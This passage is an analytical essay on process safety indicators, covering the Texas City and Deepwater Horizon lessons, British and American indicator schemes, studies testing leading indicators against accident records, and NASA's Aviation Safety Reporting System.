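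A second disaster reinforced the lesson about injury rates on 20 April 2010, when a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Both disasters show that a site can have a very low injury rate just before an explosion, so a board can't treat a low rate as reassurance, though neither shows that a low rate makes an explosion more likely.

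### The British design: two indicators for each control

BP had already received this criticism after three incidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concluded that BP had not adequately measured the potential for a major accident. BP agreed at the time that its injury measure could give a "false sense of security".

The regulator, HSE, then published its own method in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide known as HSG254. The six-stage method is meant for senior managers and safety specialists at companies that already have a safety management system and want to know whether it works. Its central idea is "dual assurance", in which a company identifies its critical risk control systems, such as pipe inspection or alarm testing, and gives each system one leading and one lagging indicator.

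In this scheme, the leading indicator shows whether people are doing what the system requires, such as inspecting pipes by the due date. The lagging indicator shows whether the system has failed to produce its intended result, for example by counting the pipes that leak. Tracking both is useful because their results can differ. If pipes leak despite punctual inspections, the inspectors may be looking in the wrong places. A site with late inspections and no leaks may have been lucky.

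### The American design: four tiers

The Baker panel and the CSB asked for measures that the whole industry could share. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which American chemical engineers founded in 1985, began work on them in 2006. Its definitions became the basis of Recommended Practice 754, which the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, released in April 2010 and revised in 2016 and 2021.

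Most of the scheme depends on one event, the loss of primary containment. This is any unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the tank, pipe or other equipment that should hold it. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), which follows the 2016 edition, describes four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers releases with serious results. They include a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, an official evacuation of the neighbours, a fire or explosion that costs the company at least $100,000, or the escape of more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance within one hour.
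- Tier 2 covers smaller ones, such as a release that causes a recordable injury, a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000, or an escape above a lower set quantity.
- Tier 3 covers challenges to the barriers, including near misses and occasions when a process goes outside its limits.
- Tier 4 covers the upkeep of barriers and the discipline of the people who run them, as measured by audits, management reviews and similar checks.

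The CCPS draws the tiers as a triangle, with Tier 1 at the top. The triangle resembles Heinrich's but covers a much narrower range of events. A worker's fall from a ladder beside a reactor doesn't count unless a release caused it. The narrower scope in effect gives process accidents their own triangle, as Hale proposed.

The practice's rules for relief valves reflect a lesson from Texas City. They count a relief valve's discharge as a loss of containment, even though the valve has worked as intended and a plant could easily record the event as a success. The discharge enters Tier 1 or Tier 2 if, for instance, liquid rains down or the release goes to a place that could be unsafe. Under these rules, Texas City's managers would have had to assess all eight earlier releases from the stack.

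To compare sites of different sizes, companies divide the number of events by the hours worked and multiply by 200,000, which is roughly the number of hours 100 people work in a year. Texas City had about 1,800 BP employees, who would work about 3.6 million hours a year. Two Tier 1 events in a year would give a rate of 2 ÷ 3,600,000 × 200,000, or 0.11.

Hours worked are a better measure of how many people might slip on the stairs than of how much petrol might leak. If 800 contractors worked at the refinery for a whole year, their 1.6 million hours would reduce the rate from 0.11 to 0.08 without any improvement to the pipes. A highly automated plant will look worse than one with more workers and the same number of leaks. The number of tanks, or the amount of dangerous material on site, would arguably be a fairer divisor, but companies already record hours for their injury rates.

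### One alarm in both designs

A hypothetical fuel depot has 40 tanks, each with a high-level alarm that technicians should test once a quarter, for a total of 160 tests a year. In the first year they miss 24 tests. The managers then offer a bonus for testing on time.

| Measure (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | HSG254 | Practice 754 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm tests done on time | 136 of 160 | 160 of 160 | Leading | Tier 4 |
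| Alarms that failed a test | 4 | 5 | Lagging | Tier 3 |
| Times the liquid reached the alarm level | 30 | 60 | Not in this pair | Tier 3 |
| Small spills | 2 | 1 | Lagging | Tier 3 |
| Spills above the lower set quantity | 0 | 1 | Lagging | Tier 2 |
| Spills above the higher set quantity | 0 | 0 | Lagging | Tier 1 |

The British pair of indicators for alarm testing looks good. The share of tests done on time has risen from 85 to 100 percent, and the increase from four failures to five could easily be chance. The American Tier 3 total has risen from 36 to 66, mostly because operators are now overfilling tanks twice as often.

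The extra overfilling matters more than the better testing. An alarm that fails between quarterly tests stays broken for about six weeks on average. Five of the 160 tests in the second year found a failed alarm, so an alarm is broken about 1.6 percent of the time, and the depot should expect about 0.9 of its 60 high levels to occur while the alarm is broken. The expected number for the first year is about 0.5, even if each alarm that missed a test waited another quarter for the next one. The main protection against a big spill is therefore expected to fail when needed nearly twice as often in the second year, though the managers receive a bonus.

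A company following HSG254 properly would catch this, because tank filling is also a control system and should have its own pair of leading and lagging indicators. But someone would have to decide to measure it. If the depot counts high levels from the alarm log, a failed alarm leaves no entry, and the count misses the most dangerous cases. The count must come from a separate level gauge, though the one at Texas City could not measure above nine feet.

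### Hopkins on the two labels

In the table, a failed alarm test is a lagging indicator under the British design but is near the bottom of the triangle in the American one, below the events it is supposed to warn of. The CCPS concedes that near-miss measures may be leading or lagging and that there is no definite line between Tier 3 and Tier 4.

Andrew Hopkins took up this confusion in a 2009 article, *Thinking about process safety indicators*. He showed that the Baker panel and HSE did not use "leading" and "lagging" consistently, and he argued that the choice between the terms hardly matters. In his view, a company should identify the barriers that prevent its major accidents and measure how well they are working.

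This seems right as advice to a plant manager, who needs to know about the five dead alarms and gains nothing by classifying them. The word "leading" is somewhat misleading, though, because it suggests that someone has checked whether the number changes before accidents happen. The Baker panel, which recommended such measures, wrote that leading indicators are useful but "not absolutely predictive", since equipment can fail even when inspections are up to date. The British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), which also recommends them, goes further, stating in its guidance that leading metrics do not predict the future, though they give managers a chance to act.

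### Numbers that different sites count differently

The Baker panel asked BP for the number of overdue inspections at each of its five American refineries, and the answers show how hard it is to compare even a simple measure within one company. Inspectors check the thickness of a pipe at many separate points. At the end of 2005, Toledo, in Ohio, reported 1,803 overdue points. Carson, in California, reported 362 overdue piping systems, each with many overdue points, so the two counts could not be used to tell which refinery was further behind.

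The Whiting refinery in Indiana counted both ways and reported 51,870 overdue points for 2005 and 4,060 by mid-2006. BP gave the panel inconsistent figures for Whiting three times, then explained that the maintenance database had produced incorrect counts.

Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported no overdue vessels, tanks or relief valves for 2002. That year, BP's own auditors found 81 vessels, 37 tanks and 89 relief valves overdue there. The refinery may have cleared the backlog before it counted, but the panel's consultants also found overdue vessels and pipes on their visit, and the panel doubted the reported zeros. Yet workers at Cherry Point gave some of the most favourable answers in the panel's survey, so a refinery with unreliable records is not necessarily a bad one.

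People can also game indicators deliberately, which is hardest to prevent when the indicators record activity. According to the CSB, staff at Texas City often ticked off safety requirements that had not been met. A technician who is late with an alarm test can sign the form without doing the test, and an engineer can close an action by writing "reviewed". Large spills are harder to hide, which is a good reason to compare companies by Tier 1 events. But a manager can still argue about whether a fire reached the $100,000 threshold, and the recommended practice excludes costs such as business interruption.

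Removing bonuses isn't a complete answer either, because repair completion at Texas City apparently fell once bonuses no longer depended on it. A company could instead reward managers for finding faults, or have outsiders repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating the tests seems better, since it checks both whether the alarms work and whether the paperwork is true.

### Have the lower tiers foretold the upper ones?

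BP's annual reports show a steep fall in Tier 1 events, the most serious category, from 74 in 2011 to 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013, followed by a rise to 28 in 2014. The rise could be due to chance, but the earlier fall is too large for that. However, BP sold its Texas City and Carson refineries in 2013, which removed any later events there from its count. A count for a stable group of sites would be better evidence, though comparisons across 2016 would still need to allow for the new edition's changes to the Tier 1 and Tier 2 thresholds.

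A fall in Tier 1 events would mean fewer serious releases, but it would not show that Tier 3 or Tier 4 indicators had given any warning of them. That would require a prospective test across many sites, and nobody appears to have published one for these tiers or for Tripod Delta.

The design of the scheme helps to explain the gap. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) asks refining and petrochemical companies to report only their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. Companies choose their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures. This makes sense for managing a particular plant, but one company's Tier 4 measure may be the punctuality of alarm tests and another's the results of a fatigue survey, so researchers cannot pool them. If the institute asked every refinery for even the same two measures, such as the share of critical alarms that fail a test and the share of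 overdue relief valves, researchers could probably test them against Tier 1 events within a few years, because those events are far more common than disasters.

The Toledo refinery had 99 releases in 2005, against 17 at Carson, the next highest of the four smaller refineries. In 2022 a naphtha release at Toledo caused a fatal fire. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (CSB, 2025) notes that the CSB's report on that fire refers back to Texas City. The fire is only weak evidence that the 2005 count predicted accidents, because it is a single case and almost everything about the refinery could have changed in the 17 years between.

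### Starting from the accident: the ammonia plant

A different approach is to start with the accidents a particular plant could have and work back to the indicators. Paul Schmitz, Paul Swuste and colleagues tried this with OCI Nitrogen, a Dutch company that makes ammonia for fertiliser.

They first used a computer model of how gas spreads to estimate how far from each main piece of equipment a leak could kill people. By this estimate, the most dangerous equipment held warm liquid ammonia or pressurised synthesis gas, the mixture from which the plant makes ammonia. For this equipment they drew accident scenarios as bow-tie diagrams, with a leak at the centre, possible causes on the left, possible consequences on the right, and the barriers along the lines between them. The indicators come from the state of the barriers in each scenario. A leak is more likely when a faulty valve and a dead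 alarm are on the same path to it than when they are in separate parts of the plant.

This avoids a weakness of ordinary Tier 4 totals, which count 20 overdue tests the same wherever they are. At the invented fuel depot, a total of five dead alarms would not show whether any of them was on a tank that operators often overfill, but a scenario would. However, this approach takes a great deal of engineering work for every plant, and an indicator designed for one ammonia plant will be of little use to a refinery.

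The method can also miss an accident that nobody has thought of. Texas City's engineers would have needed a scenario in which liquid filled a 170-foot tower whose gauge covered only the levels near the bottom. Milder versions had happened often enough to justify including it, but the engineers would have known this only if someone had looked at the old start-up records. One company's ammonia plants have very few major leaks, so the researchers couldn't check their indicators against later accidents. They could compare the state of the barriers only with a calculated risk, which is based on the same scenarios.

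## Studies that tested indicators against accident records

Many studies have compared leading indicators with accident records, but most of them are too weak to show that an indicator gave any warning. The broadest count is in *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), which the York Health Economics Consortium produced for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The review went through 4,339 records and found 48 relevant studies in English from 2010 onwards, mostly about construction or energy companies. In 27 of the 48, at least some indicators were associated with better safety results. The effect was unclear in 20, and one found no effect.

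All 48 studies were observational, meaning researchers recorded what companies did instead of choosing which sites used an indicator. The reviewers judged seven to have a low risk of bias, 27 a moderate risk and 14 a high risk. Eighteen of the 48 studies used data from a single company.

The total also overstates how often measures have been tested, because the reviewers counted new safety programmes as leading indicators. Twelve of the studies compared accident numbers before and after the introduction of something new, such as a leadership course for managers. Such comparisons bear on whether intervening prevents accidents, and have little to do with whether bad indicator readings predict them. All fifteen studies of a new guideline, tool or process reported an improvement, but only three tested whether it was statistically significant. These results probably reflect which programmes companies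 choose to publish more than how well safety programmes work.

### Safety climate and later incidents

Safety climate is workers' shared view, measured by questionnaire, of how much their organisation values safety. Psychologists have written a great deal about it but seldom compared it with accident records. Cooper (2019), in *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*, counted 141 studies in several earlier reviews and found that only 12 had tried to link climate to safety outcomes. Cooper works in behavioural safety, a rival approach that tries to change workers' habits, but others can easily check this count.

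*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) used better data than most such studies. In 2007, 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer answered twelve questions about process safety, some taken from the Baker panel's survey of BP refineries. The study compared each site's average answers with the company's records of environmental releases, fires and property damage for the year before the survey and the year after it.

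A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Here a negative one is good news for the questionnaire, because it means that sites with better answers had fewer incidents. With 62 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 or stronger, in either direction, to be statistically significant. These are some of the strongest that Payne and colleagues found:

| Survey question and type of incident | Incidents in the year before | Incidents in the year after |
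|---|---|---|
| Good housekeeping, minor fires | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| Good housekeeping, larger fires | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Good housekeeping, minor releases | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Good housekeeping, larger releases | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| Problems promptly corrected, minor fires | −0.35 | −0.34 |
| Problems promptly corrected, larger releases | −0.27 | −0.29 |

The rest of the results are much weaker. Of the study's 144 correlations between an answer and later incidents, five are significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. However, all five are in the expected direction and involve the two questions in the table. Because every correlation comes from the same 62 sites, all five could reflect the same real link or the same coincidence.

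A link with housekeeping is at least plausible. Payne and colleagues suggest that ordinary workers may not know whether the process equipment is well maintained but can easily see whether the site is tidy. The link does not fit well with Groeneweg's untested example, in which the organisation with excellent housekeeping was the less safe of the two.

The strongest correlation, −0.44, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between sites. The study compared numbers of incidents with no stated adjustment for site size, and a big plant may well have both more fires and more mess. So the study gives modest support to the claim that bad readings predict later accidents, but only for two questions and for small incidents. Incidents that caused more than $150,000 of damage were too rare to analyse.

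Payne later studied another company, an oil and gas firm in the Middle East. *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne, Véchot and Ashraf, 2023) compared a survey of 748 people in 36 departments, conducted mostly in late 2018, with records of 940 process-safety events from 2009 to 2020. Every correlation was positive, meaning that departments with a better climate tended to have more events. The correlations were significant only for 2010, 2011 and 2013. For the two years after the survey they were 0.20 and 0.15, neither of them significant.

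The researchers attribute the positive correlations to improvements that departments with many events made and that workers had noticed by 2018. That could be right, but the correlations may simply reflect differences between offices and the plant. Only 5 to 13 of the 36 departments recorded any events in a given year, and the questions that contributed most to the positive correlations were about toolbox talks, the short safety briefings that crews hold before a job. An office department has few leaks and probably few toolbox talks. Either way, the study does not support the claim that a bad climate score predicts process accidents. With 36 departments, it could have missed a weak link, but a weak link in the expected direction would more likely have produced at least a few negative correlations.

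A difference in hazard can also make an indicator appear linked to accidents when it isn't. Cooper describes a 2006 study of 41,608 workers in 19 industries, in which industries with a better safety climate had fewer injury claims. When the researchers allowed for how dangerous each industry was, the association disappeared. Foundry workers, for example, have more accidents than insurance office workers and are likely to have a lower opinion of safety at work. Comparing sites within one company, as Payne did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

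### Accidents that change the score

A low climate score may be the result of an earlier fire rather than a sign of a future one. In the 2010 study, climate scores correlated about as strongly with earlier incidents as with later ones. The researchers treat this as a merit because it suggests that employees notice what happens around them.

This is a merit if the purpose is to find out whether workers are paying attention. But a manager who wants a forecast already has last year's fire records and needs to know whether the survey adds anything to them. That depends on how consistently the same sites have fires from year to year, which Payne and colleagues don't report.

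Suppose the correlation between a site's minor fires in one year and in the next is 0.8. After controlling for last year's fires, the correlation between the housekeeping question and this year's fires is (−0.44 + 0.40 × 0.8) ÷ √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.8²)), or about −0.22, which is too weak to be statistically significant with 62 sites. If the correlation between the years is only 0.5, the same formula gives about −0.30, and the manager would still learn something from the housekeeping question that wasn't in the fire records.

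Other studies have found that safety climate and accidents predict each other. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Kongsvik and colleagues of 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations. Climate scores predicted incidents over the next twelve months, and incidents over the previous twelve months predicted the scores. Beus and colleagues (2010) combined 53 studies of climate and injuries and found that injuries predicted climate somewhat better than climate predicted injuries.

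Counts of safety activity are also hard to interpret, because they can respond to injuries as well as predict them. Lingard and colleagues followed a single Australian construction project for five years. The numbers of toolbox talks, audits and similar activities predicted later injury rates, and injury rates predicted later changes in those activities. The second result is what one would expect if managers hold more talks after someone is hurt. A researcher who looked only at a month with many injuries might wrongly conclude that safety talks cause injuries.

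Cooper goes further and argues that climate scores predict accidents only because managers see a bad score and act on it. This can't explain the usual finding that low scores precede more accidents, because fixing problems should weaken that link. His argument fits better with a 2003 Danish study he cites, by Dyreborg and Mikkelsen. The enterprises with the highest climate scores went on to have more accidents than the others, while those with the lowest scores had none in the follow-up period. Managers at the low-scoring enterprises may have fixed problems while those at the high-scoring ones relaxed.

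### Scores and accidents from the same people

Many studies ask workers about the safety climate and about their accidents in the same questionnaire. A worker who is angry with the company may rate the climate harshly and also recall every minor injury, while one who wants to please the boss may rate it generously and leave injuries out. The answers are then correlated even if the climate has no effect on accidents.

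In the 2023 oil company survey, general safety climate had no significant relation to the company's accident records in any of the twelve years. But workers were also asked how often they or their colleagues had been injured in the past six months without reporting it, and those who thought well of the climate said this had happened less often. The correlations were about −0.1, which accounts for around 1 percent of the variation and is significant only because more than 700 people answered.

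If that small effect is real, it would also bias company records, because departments with a poor climate would leave out more of their injuries and so look safer than they are. A researcher could then miss a true link between climate and injuries by using the records, or find a false one by using the questionnaire.

The York reviewers include a study of 426 workers on high-rise building sites in Pakistan, who rated the safety climate and reported their own accidents and near misses over the past twelve months. Better ratings went with fewer reported accidents. Because the accidents came before the ratings, the study can show only that poor ratings go with past accidents, and even that evidence is weakened because the same workers supplied both. The reviewers still rated its risk of bias as low, so their seven best studies are not all strong evidence for prediction.

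Researchers in Denmark used national surveys of 63,500 workers to calculate the risk of long-term sickness absence. Workers who reported four or five problems with the safety climate had a significantly higher risk than those who reported none. The study was large and measured safety climate before the absences, so it supports the claim that poor indicator readings predict later harm. But long sick leave may result from depression or a bad back unrelated to any accident.

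### Audits and contractors' records

Audits let outsiders inspect a site without relying on its workers' opinions. Frank Bird, known for the accident triangle, and George Germain developed one such audit, the International Safety Rating System, in 1985. They adapted it from an audit used in South African mining. It has 20 elements with about a dozen questions each, and the answers produce a score that companies can compare. Swuste and colleagues, citing studies from 1988 and 1991, state that its questions had no clear relationship to accidents. They don't say how many sites those studies covered, and a small study could easily miss a real relationship.

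Robson and colleagues compared audit scores with injury compensation claims at 1,240 firms in Ontario, in a study that the York review rated at low risk of bias. Most of the correlations were not significant, and with this many firms, a small sample is a less likely explanation. In a few cases better audits went with fewer claims, but these cases differed between the first and second audits, which suggests they were chance findings.

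In a Finnish study of 126 companies, those with higher scores on Elmeri+, a simple observation method, had lower accident rates on all three measures, though not in every industry. Laitinen and colleagues collected the scores and accident figures over the same three years and described the design as cross-sectional. The study is therefore stronger evidence that low scores accompany accidents than that they precede them.

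*Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (Salas and Hallowell, 2016) reports the highest correlation in this literature. The study used more than 60,000 data points from 261 contractors in oil and gas construction. Salas and Hallowell grouped the candidate indicators statistically, kept those that helped to explain injury rates, and built a formula from them. The correlation between the injury rates calculated from the formula and the actual rates was 0.73. For injury severity, it was 0.53.

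Such a formula is bound to fit the contractors it came from. If a researcher tries 200 worthless indicators at the usual 5 percent level, about ten will pass, and a formula built from those ten will fit the existing data but not the next contractor's. The important test is therefore on new data. Salas and Hallowell report that their formulas also fitted a new set of contractor data well, a test most researchers in this field have not attempted. However, the two correlations appear to describe the original contractors, and the good fit on new ones is evidence of forecasting only if their indicators were scored before their injuries happened.

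The York reviewers rated the study at moderate risk of bias and listed it among those that relied on self-reported data. A contractor that exaggerates its training hours may also leave out some injuries, while an honest one probably reports both accurately. This difference alone would produce a correlation between reported good practice and low injury rates. The study is good evidence that certain indicators are correlated with injury rates and suggestive evidence that they predict them.

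### Injuries, near misses and deaths in American mines

Yorio and colleagues, who work for a US government research institute, avoided some of these problems by using records that mines must file by law. They followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and tested whether injuries and near misses in one year predicted a fatal event in the next, adjusting for hours worked. Over the period, 469 miners died in 413 fatal events.

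Each extra near miss raised the odds of a fatal event the following year by 3 percent. Each injury that caused lost working days raised them by 2 percent, and each less serious reportable injury by 4 percent. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect, perhaps because there were few of them.

These effects are small, but they compound. If a mine has a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal event next year, ten extra near misses multiply its odds by 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.34, and the chance becomes about 1 in 370. An inspector with a hundred mines on a list could reasonably visit that one first, though a death there would still be unlikely.

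The sample is large and the injuries and near misses were recorded before the deaths, so the study is some of the best evidence that such records are associated with later deaths. However, injuries are the standard lagging indicator, so it doesn't test what most companies call a leading indicator. The near misses are also much more serious than the trivial incidents at the bottom of Heinrich's triangle, because the law requires mines to report only certain events, such as unplanned roof falls, gas ignitions and fires that last more than 30 minutes.

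Part of the association may come from the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines in the sample produced sand and gravel, and 18 percent produced coal. The models include hours worked but not the type of mine, so if underground coal mines have both more roof falls and more deaths, near misses will predict deaths even if roof falls don't help predict which of those coal mines will have them. An earlier study by Yorio and a colleague, which covered 2000 to 2012 and included some of the same mines, also linked near misses to later deaths. In that study, however, disabling injuries predicted deaths and milder ones did not, the reverse of the later result.

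Yorio and colleagues then tested whether fatal events predicted later near-miss reports. In the year after a fatal event, a mine's near-miss reports were 67 percent higher than otherwise expected, while none of its injury counts changed significantly. If the mine had become more dangerous, injuries should probably have risen too. More likely, workers reported a larger share of near misses because people who have just lost a colleague take a roof fall more seriously. A sudden increase in near-miss reports is therefore not by itself a sign that a mine is becoming more dangerous.

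Differences in reporting may explain why the link changes direction between industries. Yorio and colleagues cite research on construction in which efforts to bring already low injury figures close to zero were associated with more deaths, and a study in which most American states with higher rates of fatal accidents had lower rates of other injuries. One explanation is that pressure for good figures leads people to hide injuries. A hospital may also have many incident reports because its staff are careless or because they report honestly. Comparing report rates with death rates mixes these two effects, so a study could find no association because they cancelled out.

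### Whether small accidents share causes with large ones

The mining study can't show whether small events share causes with disasters, because 392 of its 413 fatal events killed only one person. The researchers also counted the 2010 Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 miners, as a single event, the same as an accident with one death. This was statistically sensible because it kept one disaster from dominating the results, but it also meant that the explosion had little influence on the model.

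The most direct tests compare the causes of events at different levels of severity. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) did this for British railway incidents. Bellamy (2015), as summarised by Yorio and colleagues, used a much larger set of 23,000 serious reportable accidents. She concluded that frequent, less severe accidents provide information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard, much as Hale proposed.

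Investigators look harder after a death than after a near miss, which probably weakens all comparisons of this kind. Some of the difference in recorded causes may come from the depth of the investigation, which could hide a real similarity. The same bias can't easily create a false similarity, so positive results like Bellamy's are a little more convincing.

National trends are a cruder test. If minor and serious injuries had the same causes, safety measures that removed those causes should reduce both. Cooper finds that British injuries leading to a few days off work fell by about 66 percent after 1989/90, while deaths and major injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year. The ratio of serious to less serious injuries rose from 0.13 in 1986/87 to 0.35 in 2017/18.

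Some of this is an artefact, because in 2012 the regulator stopped requiring employers to report absences of between three and seven days, and the number of reports fell by 29,000 in a year. But adding 29,000 reports back to the latest figure would still leave a ratio of about 0.25, almost double the original. This is fairly strong evidence against a fixed ratio but weaker evidence against shared causes, because the total combines all types of accident, including falls, vehicles and machinery, and Bellamy's finding predicts a link only within each type.

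The York review contains one study that measured both minor and serious harm before and after a single change. Choe and colleagues compared the five years before the American regulator revised its rules for erecting steel structures with the five years after. Injuries that kept workers at home fell significantly. Deaths also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. This could mean that the new rules mostly prevented milder accidents, or that there were too few deaths to tell.

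The most useful results for a chemical plant are those about small fires and releases, such as the housekeeping results in the 2010 study, because these events are the same kind of hazard as a large explosion. Nobody has checked whether the link also holds for large explosions, and they are so rare that a single company probably never could.

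## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics have sent NASA, the US space agency, more than 2.3 million reports of mistakes and hazards through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Almost all of these reports are voluntary. The collection is much larger than the one researchers have studied from American mines, which must by law report certain kinds of near misses.

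### The crash of TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was descending in poor visibility towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they reached 7,000 feet, according to *Boeing 727-231*, a case history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. The plane hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

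The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend too early. The captain saw a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart but ignored it because it applied to a route he wasn't flying. He didn't ask the controller what the clearance meant. Another crew questioned a similar clearance and made a radar-guided approach instead.

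In Reason's terms, the early descent was an active failure. The latent condition was the phrase "cleared for the approach", which pilots and controllers understood differently. Various organisations had seen a problem with it for several years.

Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mt. Weather, Virginia, in December 1974, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the investigators' findings in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, United, which had an anonymous reporting programme, learned of the event and warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. This is a clear case of a near miss and an accident with the same cause, and somebody had reported and understood the near miss in time.

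### What happens to a report

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975 but soon handed the work to NASA, because it recognised that people would not trust an agency that could also punish them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the private pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's reasoning. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976.

In a 2023 report, someone told NASA that two official charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, the oval that planes fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon called GIPPER. If the reporter was a pilot who had followed her chart, a controller using the other one might have thought she had disobeyed him.

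She fills in a form, which takes about half an hour. Her name and address go on the identification strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one of them may telephone her to clear up a detail. NASA then removes anything that could identify her, returns the strip to her as a receipt and destroys the original report. If the controller has also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record.

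Her protection from punishment is limited. The FAA may not ask NASA who she is or use her report against her, but the controller could still tell the FAA what he saw, and the FAA could find that she had broken a rule. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, it would then neither fine her nor suspend her licence, provided that:

- she broke the rule by accident;
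- the event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

The returned strip is her proof that she filed a report. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them, so those reports are not confidential. These limits make the waiver hard to abuse, but they also give people little reason to report deliberate shortcuts. The system therefore probably receives relatively few reports of such shortcuts, which were common in the fatal accidents that Shell analysed.

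NASA can't order changes. When its analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever is responsible for it. In the GIPPER case, an FAA chart office confirmed that the charts didn't match and said it expected to correct them by 5 October 2023. NASA also publishes selected reports in an online database and prints excerpts in *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its first years. It now usually receives more than 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The latest count, in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), is 11,992 for June 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent almost half of them. NASA issued 35 alerts that month, or about one for every 340 reports, and 16 of them concerned airport facilities or procedures.

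The system is cheap, with a contract cost of about $24 per report. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement*, written to renew permission to collect the forms, gives a contract cost of about $3 million a year and an expected 126,000 reports.

### Airline programmes, controller programmes and flight recorders

The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for people who work in aviation, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which studied them as possible models for AI incident reporting. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is for the staff of a particular airline or charter company. A committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the union reads each report and decides how to respond. It can retrain a crew or rewrite a checklist within weeks, which NASA cannot do.

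When an airline runs its own reporting programme, other airlines may never hear what it finds, a weakness United's programme had in 1974. Airlines now reduce this problem by forwarding their reports to NASA, which expected to receive 107,100 of its 126,000 annual reports (85 percent) this way.

Controllers have a similar programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), with its own rules on penalties. The waiver in the FAA's circular doesn't apply to controllers whom ATSAP covers. This is probably one reason NASA received only 432 reports from controllers in June 2026, and that number can't be used to estimate how often controllers make mistakes.

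Pilots and controllers also see different parts of the same event. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, an official named Teixeira describes controllers finally learning why pilots acted as they did. He considered complicated satellite-based procedures one of the most significant causes of planes leaving their assigned altitude. Some older aircraft couldn't follow these procedures without help, which a controller would not see on radar.

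Recorded flight data don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance programmes, airlines copy data from planes' recorders, and software flags events such as an approach that was too fast. Recorders are also more accurate than people. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance. But the software flags only the events it is programmed to detect. If the United crew had descended smoothly to 1,800 feet, a program that checked only speeds and rates of descent would have found nothing wrong. Nor could any recorder have shown that the pilots had misunderstood a phrase.

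The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines de-identified reports and recorded data from airlines with the FAA's own records, such as radar tracks. Analysts can then check whether an event that one pilot describes also happens to crews who never filed a report. ASRS has no such check, since NASA doesn't verify the reports it receives.

### Why a count of reports is not a measure of risk

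The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the reporting rate. If 1,000 events happen in a year and people report 10 percent of them, there will be 100 reports. If safety then improves and only 700 events happen the next year, but people report 20 percent of them, there will be 140 reports, an increase of 40 percent even though events fell by 30 percent.

A manager who took this for a decline in safety might reprimand the people in the reports. The reporting rate could then drop to 5 percent, and if the number of events went back up to 1,000, the manager would see 50 reports and wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

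The number of ASRS reports can change without a matching change in risk. Monthly reports have grown about 25-fold since the 1970s, while air traffic has grown much less and fatal airline accidents have become rarer. If another large airline starts forwarding its reports, NASA's total rises even if no more events occur. In 2020 the total fell from 107,879 to 65,656, mainly because the pandemic grounded so many planes.

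A falling count can be just as hard to interpret, because the count alone doesn't show whether safety improved or people reported less. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a programme for charter operators with 292 members. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the foundation suggested that seasonal effects, better safety or lower participation might explain the drop. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats the year's reduction as an encouraging sign, but also says the foundation will check for "Reporting Fatigue".

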